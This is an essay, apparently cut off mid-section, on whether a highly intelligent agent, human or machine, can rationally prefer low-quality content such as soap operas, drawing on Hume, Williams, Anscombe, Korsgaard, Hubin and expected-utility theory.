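# Can a Rational, Intelligent Agent Prefer Low-Quality Content? What Rationality Requires of Preferences

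## The question, and the distinctions needed to answer it

Philosophers and economists describe beliefs, actions and, with less confidence, preferences as rational or irrational. Most accept that a person can be irrational in believing something against the evidence, or in choosing a means that defeats her own purpose. They disagree about whether she can be irrational in what she wants for its own sake. Many people expect that a very intelligent mind would eventually lose its taste for trash, such as formulaic serials, gossip or pointless goals. Whether they are right depends partly on how that disagreement is resolved.

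Suppose that Ada, who may be a person or a machine, is excellent at solving hard problems and spends all her free time watching formulaic soap operas that repeat the same plots about once a season. She tries a drama that a colleague recommends and agrees that it is better written than any of her soaps. That evening she goes back to the soaps. Is she making a mistake, and if so, what kind?

Whether Ada is a person matters less than one might expect. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* describes cognitive agents that form beliefs about the world, evaluate the world as they believe it to be, plan to make it more to their liking, act on the plan, and then repeat the cycle. Pollock counts both human beings and the autonomous agents that AI researchers envisage as agents of this kind. Such an agent can plainly go wrong in its beliefs or its planning. The puzzle about Ada is whether her evaluations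 can also go wrong when the rest of the cycle is in order.

### Three senses of "low quality"

A programme can be poorly made, uninformative, or of little lasting benefit to the viewer. These failings often occur separately. A slapstick film may be expertly made but teach its viewers nothing, while a clumsily written manual may be full of facts.

Ada's story as told is about craft. Most people want to allow that a judgement of craft can be mistaken, and Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, describes an account that allows this, which the philosopher Jerrold Levinson developed from Hume. Roughly, an artwork's value is its capacity to give intrinsically rewarding experiences to ideal critics, people whose sensibilities are developed enough to appreciate the masterpieces fully. By that standard Ada would be wrong if she claimed that the soaps were the better work, but she agrees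 with the critics about quality and still spends her evenings on the soaps. The remaining question is whether a correct opinion about craft obliges anyone to want the better-made thing. Levinson thinks that people who seek aesthetic value ought to bring their responses into line with the ideal, but Ada may reply that she isn't seeking aesthetic value after work. Levinson himself sees a drawback in the ideal, because personal taste partly makes us who we are and ideal critics all share the same preferences. Riggle doubts that this drawback undermines the ideal. He points out that a person can have practical reasons to believe some falsehood even though believing only truths remains the ideal for belief. Similarly, Ada could grant that the critics have the best taste there is and still have reasons of another kind for not changing hers.

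Content may be called low-quality because it is uninformative or inaccurate. Someone who watches an hour of soap opera learns little that she could not have predicted, and an hour of gossip may leave her with false beliefs. Whether that counts against her depends on whether she wants to learn anything in her free time, or ought to want to, and we can answer that without judging how well the soap opera is written.

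Lasting benefit is the hardest of the three to pin down, because people mean different things by someone's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates three views of welfare:

- On the material view, welfare lies in conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare. The soaps harm Ada only if they eat into these, say by costing her sleep and then her job.
- On the wish-based view, she fares better the more her wishes come true. An evening of soaps then counts in her favour, unless someone shows that the wish rests on misinformation or defeats itself.
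- On the view that ties welfare to a mental state such as happiness or satisfaction, everything turns on how the soaps leave her feeling.

The entry treats welfare as the good of individual human beings. Anyone who says that the soaps are bad for a machine must therefore explain what it means for a machine's life to go well or badly, though they can say that the scripts are bad without explaining this.

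Some of the intuitive case against Ada probably comes from confusing these senses. A listener is told that the drama is better written and takes this to mean that it would be better for her.

### Liking, preferring and judging better

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four concepts that people express with the word "prefer". When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys ground beef more. A politician who says she prefers one policy to another means that she judges it superior. An employer who gives preference to one group of applicants favours them, without necessarily liking them more or thinking them better. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad is asking which she chooses.

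We know that Ada chooses the soaps and judges the drama better written, but not which she enjoys more. She may well enjoy the soaps more, but plenty of people put off a film for months and then enjoy it thoroughly. Her judgement is also limited. Hausman calls a comparative evaluation partial when it ranks things by one criterion and total when it takes in every consideration the agent thinks relevant. His example is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to government health care on ideological grounds, favour bolstering the National Health Service on political ones, and then have to adjudicate between the two. "Better written" is a partial evaluation, so Ada can rank the drama higher for its writing and the soaps higher for ease and familiarity, and still rank the soaps higher overall without contradicting herself.

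Hausman argues that preferences in economics should be total comparative evaluations, and that these determine what people choose unless they make a mistake in acting on them. For questions about rationality, it helps to distinguish preferring an option from judging it better, even when the judgement takes everything into account. A preference ranks one option above another and guides choice. Judging an option better is closer to having a belief about it. People do seem to judge that one way of spending the evening would be better overall and then prefer another. If preferring and judging better were the same, nobody could do this, and we could not state one of the more interesting charges against Ada.

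Ada's viewing record does not show what she prefers either. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, but choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Ada might skip the drama because she mistakenly believes the series has ended, and the observer would then wrongly attribute her choice to taste.

Philosophers disagree about whether machines can have preferences. Some hold that preferences are states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, these philosophers deny that machines have any and say that a machine only behaves in ways an observer can interpret as choosing. Functionalists define a preference by its role in weighing options and moving an agent to act, so animals and machines could have preferences. On the functionalist view, the question about Ada is the same whether or not she is a machine. On the state-of-mind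 view, if she is a machine, we can ask only whether her choices form a consistent pattern.

### Ends, means and intelligence

Suppose Ada watches soaps because they rest her for the next day's problems. Her preference is instrumental, meaning that she wants the soaps as a means to something else, and one can criticise it by showing that a walk would rest her better. If she would keep watching even with nothing further to gain, her preference is final, meaning that she wants the soaps for their own sake. The dispute is about final preferences, since few people would find it odd for a brilliant agent to use low-quality content as a means, as a scholar of popular television does.

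The distinction between means and ends is not always clear, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that philosophers often count as a means whatever helps to constitute an end, as well as whatever causes it. Playing one measure of a sonata, for example, partly constitutes playing the sonata. Watching an hour of soap opera may likewise partly constitute an enjoyable evening. If enjoyment is what Ada wants for its own sake, the soaps are a means to it, and she is making an ordinary error if she would enjoy the drama more. The hard case is therefore one in which she wants these programmes in particular, or would enjoy nothing else as much.

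Intelligence, in the sense that makes Ada puzzling, is skill at achieving goals across a wide range of problems. A different definition could also require good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. Ada would then be unintelligent by definition, but we would still have to ask whether an agent that solves problems superbly can lack that judgement. The narrow definition does not by itself show that such an agent is possible. The orthogonality thesis claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, and that claim needs an argument.

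### Kinds of rationality

Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. Philosophers dispute it less than any other kind of rationality. Suppose Ada intends to catch the eight o'clock episode and believes that she will miss it unless she decides to leave the laboratory now. If she still does not intend to leave, she fails by her own standards, even though the episode is trash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* notes that the instrumental principle assumes nothing about whether reason can scrutinise the ends themselves, which partly explains why it has seemed so uncontroversial.

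Epistemic rationality is believing in proportion to one's evidence. The seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) quotes Thomas Kelly's definition, on which one believes what one's evidence strongly supports and refrains from believing what it makes improbable. Ada would fall short of this standard if she insisted that the soaps sharpen her reasoning while her error rate climbed after every late night. Showing her the figures might change that belief, but it need not change what she wants to watch, because she may never have wanted the soaps to sharpen her reasoning.

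The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) draws another distinction, independent of this one. Agents are structurally rational when their attitudes fit together, whatever the content of those attitudes. They are substantively rational when they respond correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against particular ends. One can assess structure while staying neutral on content. In the entry's example, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. People with opposed politics can agree that he is incoherent while disagreeing about which belief he should drop. Likewise, a critic who despises soap operas and a fan who loves them should be able to agree on whether Ada's attitudes fit together.

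As described, they do. In their entry, Kiesewetter and Worsnip list the most plausible forms of structural irrationality, including contradictory intentions, means-end incoherence, as in the eight o'clock example, and circular preferences. Ada shows none of these. She comes closest to akrasia, which is believing that one ought, all things considered, to do something and yet not intending to do it. But believing that the drama is better written is very different from believing that she ought, all things considered, to watch it tonight. If she believed the latter and still didn't intend to watch it, she would be a standard example of structural irrationality, though a few philosophers disagree even about that case.

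Ada's preference is most open to criticism on grounds of substantive rationality. The encyclopedia's example is a man who gambles his life savings on a horse race. His attitudes may fit together perfectly, but the plan still seems irrational because the reasons against it are so strong. Whether there are similar reasons against watching the soaps depends on where reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire for its own sake is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Theories that derive reasons from desires imply that he ought to press it, while theories that derive them from what has independent value presumably do not. The same distinction applies to Ada, though her desire is harmless. If her reasons come from her desires, and she most wants to watch the soaps,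 then they are what she has reason to watch. If her reasons come from independent value, the poor craft may count against the soaps, but it could be a weak reason that an evening's pleasure easily outweighs.

Defenders of substantive rationality usually add that only reasons accessible to the agent can make her irrational. In John Broome's example, Lois eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational for ignoring it, because she could not have known about it. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, also think that a reasons-based account of substantive rationality works best when the reasons are relative to the agent's evidence, though they find that idea hard to make precise. Ignorance would excuse Ada if she had never heard of the drama, but she has watched some of it and conceded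 the point about the writing.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "rationality". Broome and T. M. Scanlon, among others, reserve it for structural rationality. They accept that a person can have reasons against what she does, but they don't call her irrational for acting against those reasons. They could consistently think that Ada has most reason to watch something else and that she is perfectly rational. Sergio Tenenbaum uses the word more broadly. In *Rational Powers in Action I* (The Brains Blog, 2021), his ideally rational agent efficiently pursues a conception of the good life that its knowledge warrants, and choosing that conception is a matter of substantive rationality. By his standard, Ada's brilliance bears on how efficiently she pursues her conception of the good life, but it is still an open question whether her knowledge warrants a conception with soap operas in every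 free hour.

### Four possible verdicts

The most permissive verdict is that Ada's preference for the soaps is beyond rational criticism, as long as her beliefs are sound and she chooses effective means to her ends. This view derives from Hume, who held that reason alone can neither move the will nor oppose a passion.

Under a slightly stricter test, the preference is acceptable if it is coherent. Ada would fail if she ranked the soaps above the drama, the drama above chess, and chess above the soaps. An agent with unusual tastes passes if their ranking is consistent.

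A still stricter standard makes the preference acceptable only if it matches her informed preference, the one she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. By this standard, her present liking for the soaps is at best evidence of her informed preference.

On the last verdict, the preference is irrational in itself. Even if Ada were consistent, fully informed and content after long reflection, she would still be getting something wrong, because she fails to respond to the reasons against wanting such a thing for its own sake.

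## The view that only means and beliefs can be irrational

The most permissive verdict on Ada goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the part headed *Of the will and direct passions*. By "passions" Hume means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as grief and fear, so Ada's wish to watch her soaps is a passion. Hume thinks that reason and passion never struggle for control of a person. He was writing against the view, still common, that they do and that she behaves well to the extent that reason wins.

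### Hume's argument

He starts with what reasoning can do by itself. Some reasoning concerns abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant totals his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts, and the total alone would not move him to act. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects. When we expect pleasure from something, we come to want it, and then we also want whatever we believe will bring it about. We use reasoning to identify those means, but our motivation comes from the expected pleasure. If Ada cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not motivate her.

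Hume infers that reason cannot resist a desire either. Only an opposing impulse could hold a desire back, and if reason could produce one, it could also move us to act on its own, which he has just denied. This is why he calls reason the "slave of the passions".

Anyone who rejects this psychology can reject the inference. Hume therefore adds an argument about truth and falsehood, which runs roughly as follows:

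1. Something can conflict with truth only if it represents the world as being a certain way, because falsehood is a mismatch between a representation and the thing it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing. When Hume is angry, he is simply in that state, much as he might be thirsty or more than five feet tall.
3. So a passion cannot be false, and reason, which deals in truth and falsehood, has nothing in the passion itself to object to.
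4. The beliefs that accompany a passion do represent the world, and they can be false.
5. So we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve her end because she is wrong about causes and effects.

Even then, Hume says, the judgement is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but if someone convinces him that it isn't, the longing stops. He doesn't have to use reason to overcome the desire, because it ends with the belief.

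The weakest part of this argument is the claim that passions represent nothing. Ada's desire is about tonight's episode, whereas her height isn't about anything. Modern defenders usually repair the argument by distinguishing two ways a state of mind can relate to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason gives the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. If she notices that she hasn't been shopping yet, that is a reason to give up any belief that she has, but not a reason to give up the intention. Desires seem to resemble intentions in this respect. Ada's desire can be about the episode without being a claim about how things are, so it still can't be false. This works as long as wanting something does not also involve taking it to be good, and Elizabeth Anscombe later challenged the whole approach on that point.

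### Preferring what one knows to be the lesser good

Hume famously claims that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to ...". A less well-known example from the same passage fits Ada better. Hume writes that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". Such a person knows which of two things is better for her and still wants the other more.

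So far Ada has conceded only that the drama is better written. Suppose she also concedes that she would enjoy it more than the soaps and be glad afterwards that she had watched it, but she still prefers the soaps. She is then the person Hume describes. He holds that a trivial good can produce a stronger desire than a great one if circumstances favour it, and he finds this no more mysterious than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of where it sits on the lever. He also observes that the same good excites us much more when it is near than when it is remote. Ada's circumstances favour the soaps because they are already on, she knows the characters, and she is tired.

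Ada might fail Hume's test for false suppositions if she watched because she believed that this season's plot would turn out differently. In that case, her desire should fade once she saw the scripts. She would fail his test for insufficient means if she watched in order to rest and the soaps left her more tired than before. But if she knows that the plots repeat, knows what an evening of them does to her, and wants them anyway, she passes both tests, and Hume has no others.

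Hume does explain why people feel that there must be one. Some desires, such as kindness to children, the love of life and a general appetite for what is good, are calm. We barely feel them, and because reasoning is also calm, we mistake them for reason. So if Ada feels a quiet pull towards the drama and a strong pull towards the soaps, she is likely to say that her reason favours the drama. On Hume's account she simply has two desires, one calmer than the other. He calls it "strength of mind" when calm desires prevail over violent ones, though he thinks nobody manages this all the time. He can therefore criticise Ada for lacking strength of mind this evening, which is perhaps what her colleagues have in mind, without accusing her of irrationality.

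Most philosophers now think that Hume's two tests miss some cases of irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality uses an example of John Broome's, in which a hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the open window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until he burns to death. He passes Hume's tests because he believes nothing false, but he clearly fails to take the means to his end. Ada fails in a milder way whenever she intends to be asleep by midnight, knows that another episode will prevent it, and starts the episode. The tests can also wrongly count someone as irrational. A driver who takes the wrong road to Memphis because excellent evidence misled her has chosen insufficient means, but she has not been irrational.

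Preferring an acknowledged lesser good raises a similar difficulty. The encyclopedia's entry on practical reason illustrates akrasia with someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to a conference paper. The fault is in acting against that judgment, whatever the quality of the novel. But Hume would find nothing contrary to reason in this reader, or in an akratic Ada. He is more permissive than people who ask only that an agent's attitudes fit together.

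Some scholars conclude that Hume never meant to offer a theory of rational action, and that he thought only beliefs could be reasonable or unreasonable. Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* is similarly sceptical of the norm of taking the means to our ends. Most people who now call themselves Humeans are less radical. They hold that what Ada has reason to do depends on what would best satisfy the things she wants most for their own sake. They can criticise the hotel guest, and also Ada on any night when watching soaps frustrates something she wants more. Otherwise, they agree with Hume that she isn't being irrational.

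### Williams on reasons and deliberation

Bernard Williams gave the most influential modern version of the view. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he distinguishes two readings of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive she has, while on the external reading it could be true whatever her motives were. Williams thinks that such claims are only ever true on the internal reading.

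Williams counts habits of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects as motives, along with ordinary desires. He excludes motives that depend on mistakes. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. If he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief. This account improves on Hume's because it separates what someone has reason to do from whether he is thinking rationally.

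A person can also have a reason without knowing it, if a fact she doesn't know bears closely on a motive she already has. Suppose Ada's favourite soap writer left the show years ago and now writes the drama. Ada probably has a reason to try the drama again, even before anyone tells her this.

Deliberation, for Williams, includes much more than finding means. The simplest case is choosing the most convenient or pleasant way to get something, but he lists several others, and Ada could use all of them:

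- She can fit her wants together in time, keeping the soaps for weekdays and the drama for Sunday.
- Where two wants really conflict, she can ask which matters more to her. Williams adds that this does not require some single commodity, such as pleasure, that both would supply in different amounts.
- She can make a vague want specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to decide what would make the evening entertaining.
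- She can imagine what getting her wish would be like. She might picture ten more years of the same plots and find that she no longer wants them, or imagine following the drama with a friend and discover a new desire.

Making a want specific is particularly relevant to final preferences. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks that people can come to want something for its own sake by reasoning from a more general wish. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only option is a salad, thinks that it would actually be very nice, and orders it. On Sylvan's view, she now wants the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light. Sylvan therefore rejects counting the parts of an end as means to it, which would make the soaps a means to an entertaining evening. If Sylvan is right, Ada could have reasoned her way to a final preference for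 soap operas, and could reason her way out of it in the same way.

Williams's view therefore gives a critic far more grounds for objecting than Hume's two tests do, but the critic must still begin from something Ada cares about. This matters most when the complaint is that the soaps do her no lasting good. Williams considers a person who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If this indifference does not rest on a false belief, and no deliberation from his existing motives would remove it, he has no reason to take the medicine. Williams knows this sounds harsh, but he points out that the assumptions are very strong and that we seldom know them to be true. When we insist that such a person has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well. People who tell Ada that she has reason to spend her evenings better are probably making a similar guess about her,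 and they may be right.

Williams takes the case of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, even though they know that he hates everything about military life and has no motive to join. Williams argues that if family tradition is a reason for Owen, he must be able to act on it, and that a consideration can explain what he does only if it somehow motivates him. Since family tradition does not motivate him now, the family must mean that it would if he deliberated correctly. If that deliberation started from one of his present motives, the reason would be internal after all. If it did not, Williams cannot see how Owen could reach the conclusion by reasoning, and he calls the suggestion that Owen is irrational "bluff".

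Williams still allows other criticisms. We can call a person selfish, cruel or imprudent, or say that life would be nicer if she were different. But in his view, we can't claim that such criticisms identify a failure of reason that any rational agent would have to acknowledge. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) argues that this view of reasons is the philosophical basis of his liberalism.

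Opponents such as Derek Parfit agree that a reason must be able to motivate, but they deny that the motivation has to grow out of an earlier motive. Evidence can give us a new belief without a prior wish to believe it, and on their view, appreciating what is good about the drama could likewise give Ada a new desire. Williams's own account makes this argument harder to dismiss than he supposes, because he admits that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. If imagination may create new desires and still count as deliberation, it is hard to say exactly where reasoning from Ada's existing motives ends and reasoning that gives her new ones begins. In practice the two sides may differ little over Ada, since someone who notices good writing usually cares about it at least slightly. Williams could then allow that she has a reason to watch the drama, though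 perhaps a very weak one.

### Wanting a saucer of mud, and turning on radios

Hume appears to allow that a person could want anything at all for its own sake. Anscombe denied this in her book *Intention* (1957). She imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any further purpose. We might ask whether he enjoys the mud or whether it symbolizes something. If he rejects every explanation of what he sees in it, Anscombe thinks we can no longer make sense of his claim to want it. On her view, to want something is to see it as good in some way. That way need not be moral or even respectable, and "it's pleasant" is a sufficient answer.

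If Anscombe is right, wanting involves something like a representation, and Hume was too quick to say that a desire cannot be mistaken. A Humean can accept this and reply that she has explained what it takes to have a desire, not which desires are rational. The man with the saucer hasn't shown that he has a want, so he hasn't shown that he has an irrational one. A bolder reply is that Anscombe is wrong about wanting. Some philosophers think that people can pursue an end against their better judgement while seeing nothing good about it. Someone who cannot stop picking at a scab might be an example, although relief from the itch is arguably a small good.

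Ada's defense needs neither reply. Asked what she sees in the soaps, she says that they are fun and that she likes knowing who everybody is. Anscombe accepts answers of this kind. Ada could be mistaken, for instance if the soaps had stopped being fun years ago and she hadn't noticed, but that would be an ordinary false belief about her own experience. Anscombe requires only that the agent can see some good in what she wants, even if that good is small or the alternatives offer more.

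Warren Quinn's example is a stronger objection because it concerns reasons and not just intelligibility. Hubin (2001) quotes it and replies to it in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*. Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off, but not in order to hear music or the news. According to some Humeans, a desire is a state that disposes a person to act, and desires give reasons for action. Quinn cannot see that this state gives him even a slight reason to turn on a radio, including one within easy reach. If he is right, a disposition to pursue something does not by itself make the pursuit reasonable.

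Hubin agrees that the radio man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, but denies that this is a problem for the view. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings and to become tongue-tied in front of celebrities, and nobody infers that they value doing so. A disposition to act is only part of wanting something. Hubin suspects, though, that Quinn would not be satisfied even if the man also regretted every radio he failed to turn on and felt a warm glow at the thought of radios playing, because one could still ask whether any of this gave him a reason. Hubin treats that as a different worry, about how desires could ever give rise to reasons.

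The glow does seem to change the example, however. If turning on radios delights the man, most people would say that he has some reason to do it, much as a child has some reason to press all the buttons in a lift. The disagreement is then about whether the reason comes from his desire or from the value of his delight. Ada has a reason to watch on either view, because she enjoys what she watches. Quinn's example applies instead to a viewer who feels nothing during the programmes, gets no rest from them and does not care what happens next, yet turns one on whenever she sees a blank screen. If a preference is just a ranking that guides choice, this viewer may well prefer soap operas, and Quinn would say that her preference gives her no reason to watch them. If Ada is a machine, we would have to find out which of the two viewers she resembles.

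### Can the duty to take means rest on desire?

Humeans say that rationality doesn't require Ada to want anything in particular, but most of them also say that she is irrational if she fails to take the means to what she wants. This instrumental requirement seems to apply to her whether or not she wants to comply with it. If no standards hold independently of people's desires, the requirement looks like an unexplained exception.

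Korsgaard (1997) turns this suspicion into an argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. As Hubin reconstructs it, she begins by asking how a Humean identifies a person's ends. Suppose Ada says she wants to finish a proof by Friday, then watches soaps all week. If a person most wants whatever she ends up doing, then Ada most wanted to watch soaps, and she took the means to that end. On that account, the principle that people should take the means to their ends gives no guidance, because nobody could violate it. Hubin compares such a principle to the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands the sun to set only when it is about to set anyway.

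So the Humean needs an account of Ada's ends on which her conduct can fail to serve them. Korsgaard considers two. The Humean could say that Ada's ends are the things she has reason to want, but this already applies rational standards to ends. Or the Humean could say that her ends are what she "really wants", as opposed to what tempts her at the moment. But then Ada must be required to pursue what she really wants, and this is not itself a requirement to take means to anything. Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone", because unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to the ends we have.

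Jonathan Way, in an entry on instrumental rationality for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers a student who intends to pass a class and believes that she must cheat to do it. It would be odd if merely intending to pass made it true that she ought to cheat. The view that reasons for means come only from reasons for ends avoids this result, but it requires that there be reasons for ends.

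James Dreier replies with a story by Lewis Carroll, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles offers him another premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too and still refuses the conclusion. More premises will never help, because the Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw inferences. Suppose, similarly, that Ada intends to finish her proof and believes that she will do so only if she works tonight, but does not intend to work tonight. Giving her a further desire to take the means to her ends would be useless, since she would fail to act on it in the same way. Dreier concludes that a person must already be instrumentally rational to respond to reasons at all, so instrumental rationality cannot be just another desire. This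 would explain why a Humean may accept one requirement that does not rest on desire without having to accept others.

Dreier's argument shows less than he wants it to. As the encyclopedia entry points out, even if an agent needs the habit of moving from ends to means to have any reasons, it doesn't follow that all her reasons come from her ends. Similarly, the Tortoise must be able to infer before he can learn anything from argument, but we can't conclude from this which premises are true.

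Hubin gives a different answer. He accepts that Ada ought to pursue what she really wants, since for a Humean this only repeats the original principle. The serious question is how ends that no reason supports can provide reasons for anything else. He borrows his solution from the philosophy of law. A statute is legally valid if officials enacted it as the legal system's basic rule requires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the basic rule is itself legally valid, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a correct metre. People accept the rule, and it fixes what validity is. According to Hubin, what Ada values for its own sake plays the same role. For an action to be rationally advisable for her is simply for it to serve those values, and the values themselves are neither advisable nor inadvisable.

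This answers Korsgaard, but Hubin admits that it has a drawback. When he says that the soaps are rationally advisable for Ada, he means only that they serve her ends, and he isn't endorsing her choice. He says that he would urge a committed Nazi to act against the reasons the Nazi has in this sense. A critic of Ada may reasonably reply that she never doubted that the soaps serve Ada's taste, and that she was asking about something else.

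Even if Korsgaard is right that there are norms for ends, we would still have to ask whether any of them forbids an evening of soap opera. Ada meets the conditions Korsgaard sets for choosing an end. Korsgaard holds that a person who wills an end must take it to be good in some sense and think there is a reason to pursue it, and Ada thinks the soaps are fun. Korsgaard also warns that someone who is always derailed by idleness or timidity never really wills anything. That would apply to Ada if she resolved every morning to do something else with her evening and gave in every night, but not if she watched the soaps as planned.

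Hubin's version of the view also lets a Humean consistently criticize some final preferences. He describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She knows that it is hopeless, but as long as she wants it she keeps spending time and effort on it, and her other ends suffer. The desire isn't wrong in itself, but Amelia would get more of what she wants overall if she could lose it, so she has an instrumental reason to try. The same could be true of Ada. If her taste for soaps keeps taking up evenings that she wants even more for friends or music, she has a reason to try to lose it, regardless of how well the soaps are written.

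## The view that preferences need only be coherent

Humeans who follow Hubin can already fault Ada when one thing she wants keeps her from getting another that she wants more. Economists and decision theorists have made this kind of criticism precise. Morris and Ripstein's *Practical Reason and Preference* summarises the traditional theory of rational choice, on which a rational agent acts effectively to achieve her ends given her beliefs, and to do so needs a complete and transitive ranking of those ends. The theory doesn't restrict which ends she ranks highest. If rationality requires nothing more, Ada could be irrational because her preferences don't fit together, but not because she prefers soap operas.

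### The four conditions and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known version of the theory in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any option that yields outcomes with known probabilities. A sure thing is a lottery with a single prize. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. She strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B, if A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ~ B, if both hold. A lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise is written {pA, (1−p)B}. The conditions are these:

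- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options, even if only to find them equal.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the worst option and the best is worth exactly as much to her as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both options does not reverse her preference.

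The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four conditions if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, such that A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B). EU(L), the expected utility of a lottery L, is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that prize. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that works equals a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

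Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and proved that, when these are coherent, numbers can represent them. The numbers summarise what Ada prefers but don't justify it, though it is easy to mistake them for amounts of satisfaction that she ought to maximise.

Suppose Ada can spend a free hour watching a soap, watching a documentary, or sitting in silence. She likes the soap most and silence least, so we can set u(soap) = 1 and u(silence) = 0. To find the documentary's utility, we offer her a choice between watching it for certain and a gamble that gives her the soap with probability p and silence otherwise. We vary p and find that she doesn't mind which she gets when p is 40%. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so u(documentary) = 0.4. She should therefore prefer the gamble when p is 50%, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, and the documentary when p is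 30%. If she accepts the gamble at 50% but refuses it at 60%, and her tastes haven't changed, she has broken at least one of the conditions.

The 0.4 means only that the documentary lies two-fifths of the way from silence to the soap on her utility scale. Utilities of 10, 4 and 0 would represent her preferences equally well, and so would 5, 2.6 and 1, so we can't conclude that she enjoys the soap two and a half times as much as the documentary. The same limit applies to comparisons between people. In the encyclopedia entry's example, two travellers rank three holidays identically, but one may love the top choice while the other merely finds it the least bad. Ada's utilities could likewise be the same whether she adores the soaps or just minds them less than the alternatives.

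### Swapping the labels

Suppose Bea has Ada's preferences with the soap and the documentary swapped, so that the documentary has utility 1 for her, the soap 0.4 and silence 0. Most people would say that Bea has better taste. To see whether Bea does better than Ada on the four conditions, for any lottery L, let L* be the same lottery with the soap and the documentary swapped. Then, for any lotteries A and B, Bea likes B at least as much as A exactly when Ada likes B* at least as much as A*.

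Bea's preferences are complete, because Ada can compare A* with B* whatever A and B are. They are transitive, because if A ≼ B ≼ C in Bea's ranking, then A* ≼ B* ≼ C* in Ada's, so Ada has A* ≼ C* and Bea has A ≼ C. Continuity carries over with the same probabilities. Where Ada is indifferent between a sure documentary and a 40% chance of the soap, Bea is indifferent between a sure soap and a 40% chance of the documentary. Bea's preferences also satisfy independence, because exchanging the labels in a mixture of A and C gives the same mixture of A* and C*, so any violation by Bea would also be a violation by Ada.

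The argument works because the conditions refer to outcomes only through the variables A, B and C. We could replace the soap with an hour of staring at a wall, and an agent who liked the wall best could still meet the conditions. As with Ravi's beliefs about taxes, we can assess how the preferences fit together without judging what they are about. The conditions therefore cannot separate good taste from bad, whether we judge taste by craft, information or lasting benefit. Ada could still fail them, but only by having inconsistent preferences, and Bea could fail them in the same way.

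### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the transitivity condition is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Ada attends to different things depending on which two options she is comparing. Between the soap and the news, she thinks about rest and prefers the soap. Between the news and a film, she thinks about learning something and prefers the news. Between the film and the soap, she thinks about craft and prefers the film. Each preference seems sensible, but together they form a cycle. Larry Temkin and others think such shifts can make intransitive preferences reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a buyer who compares cars for speed, then safety, then beauty.

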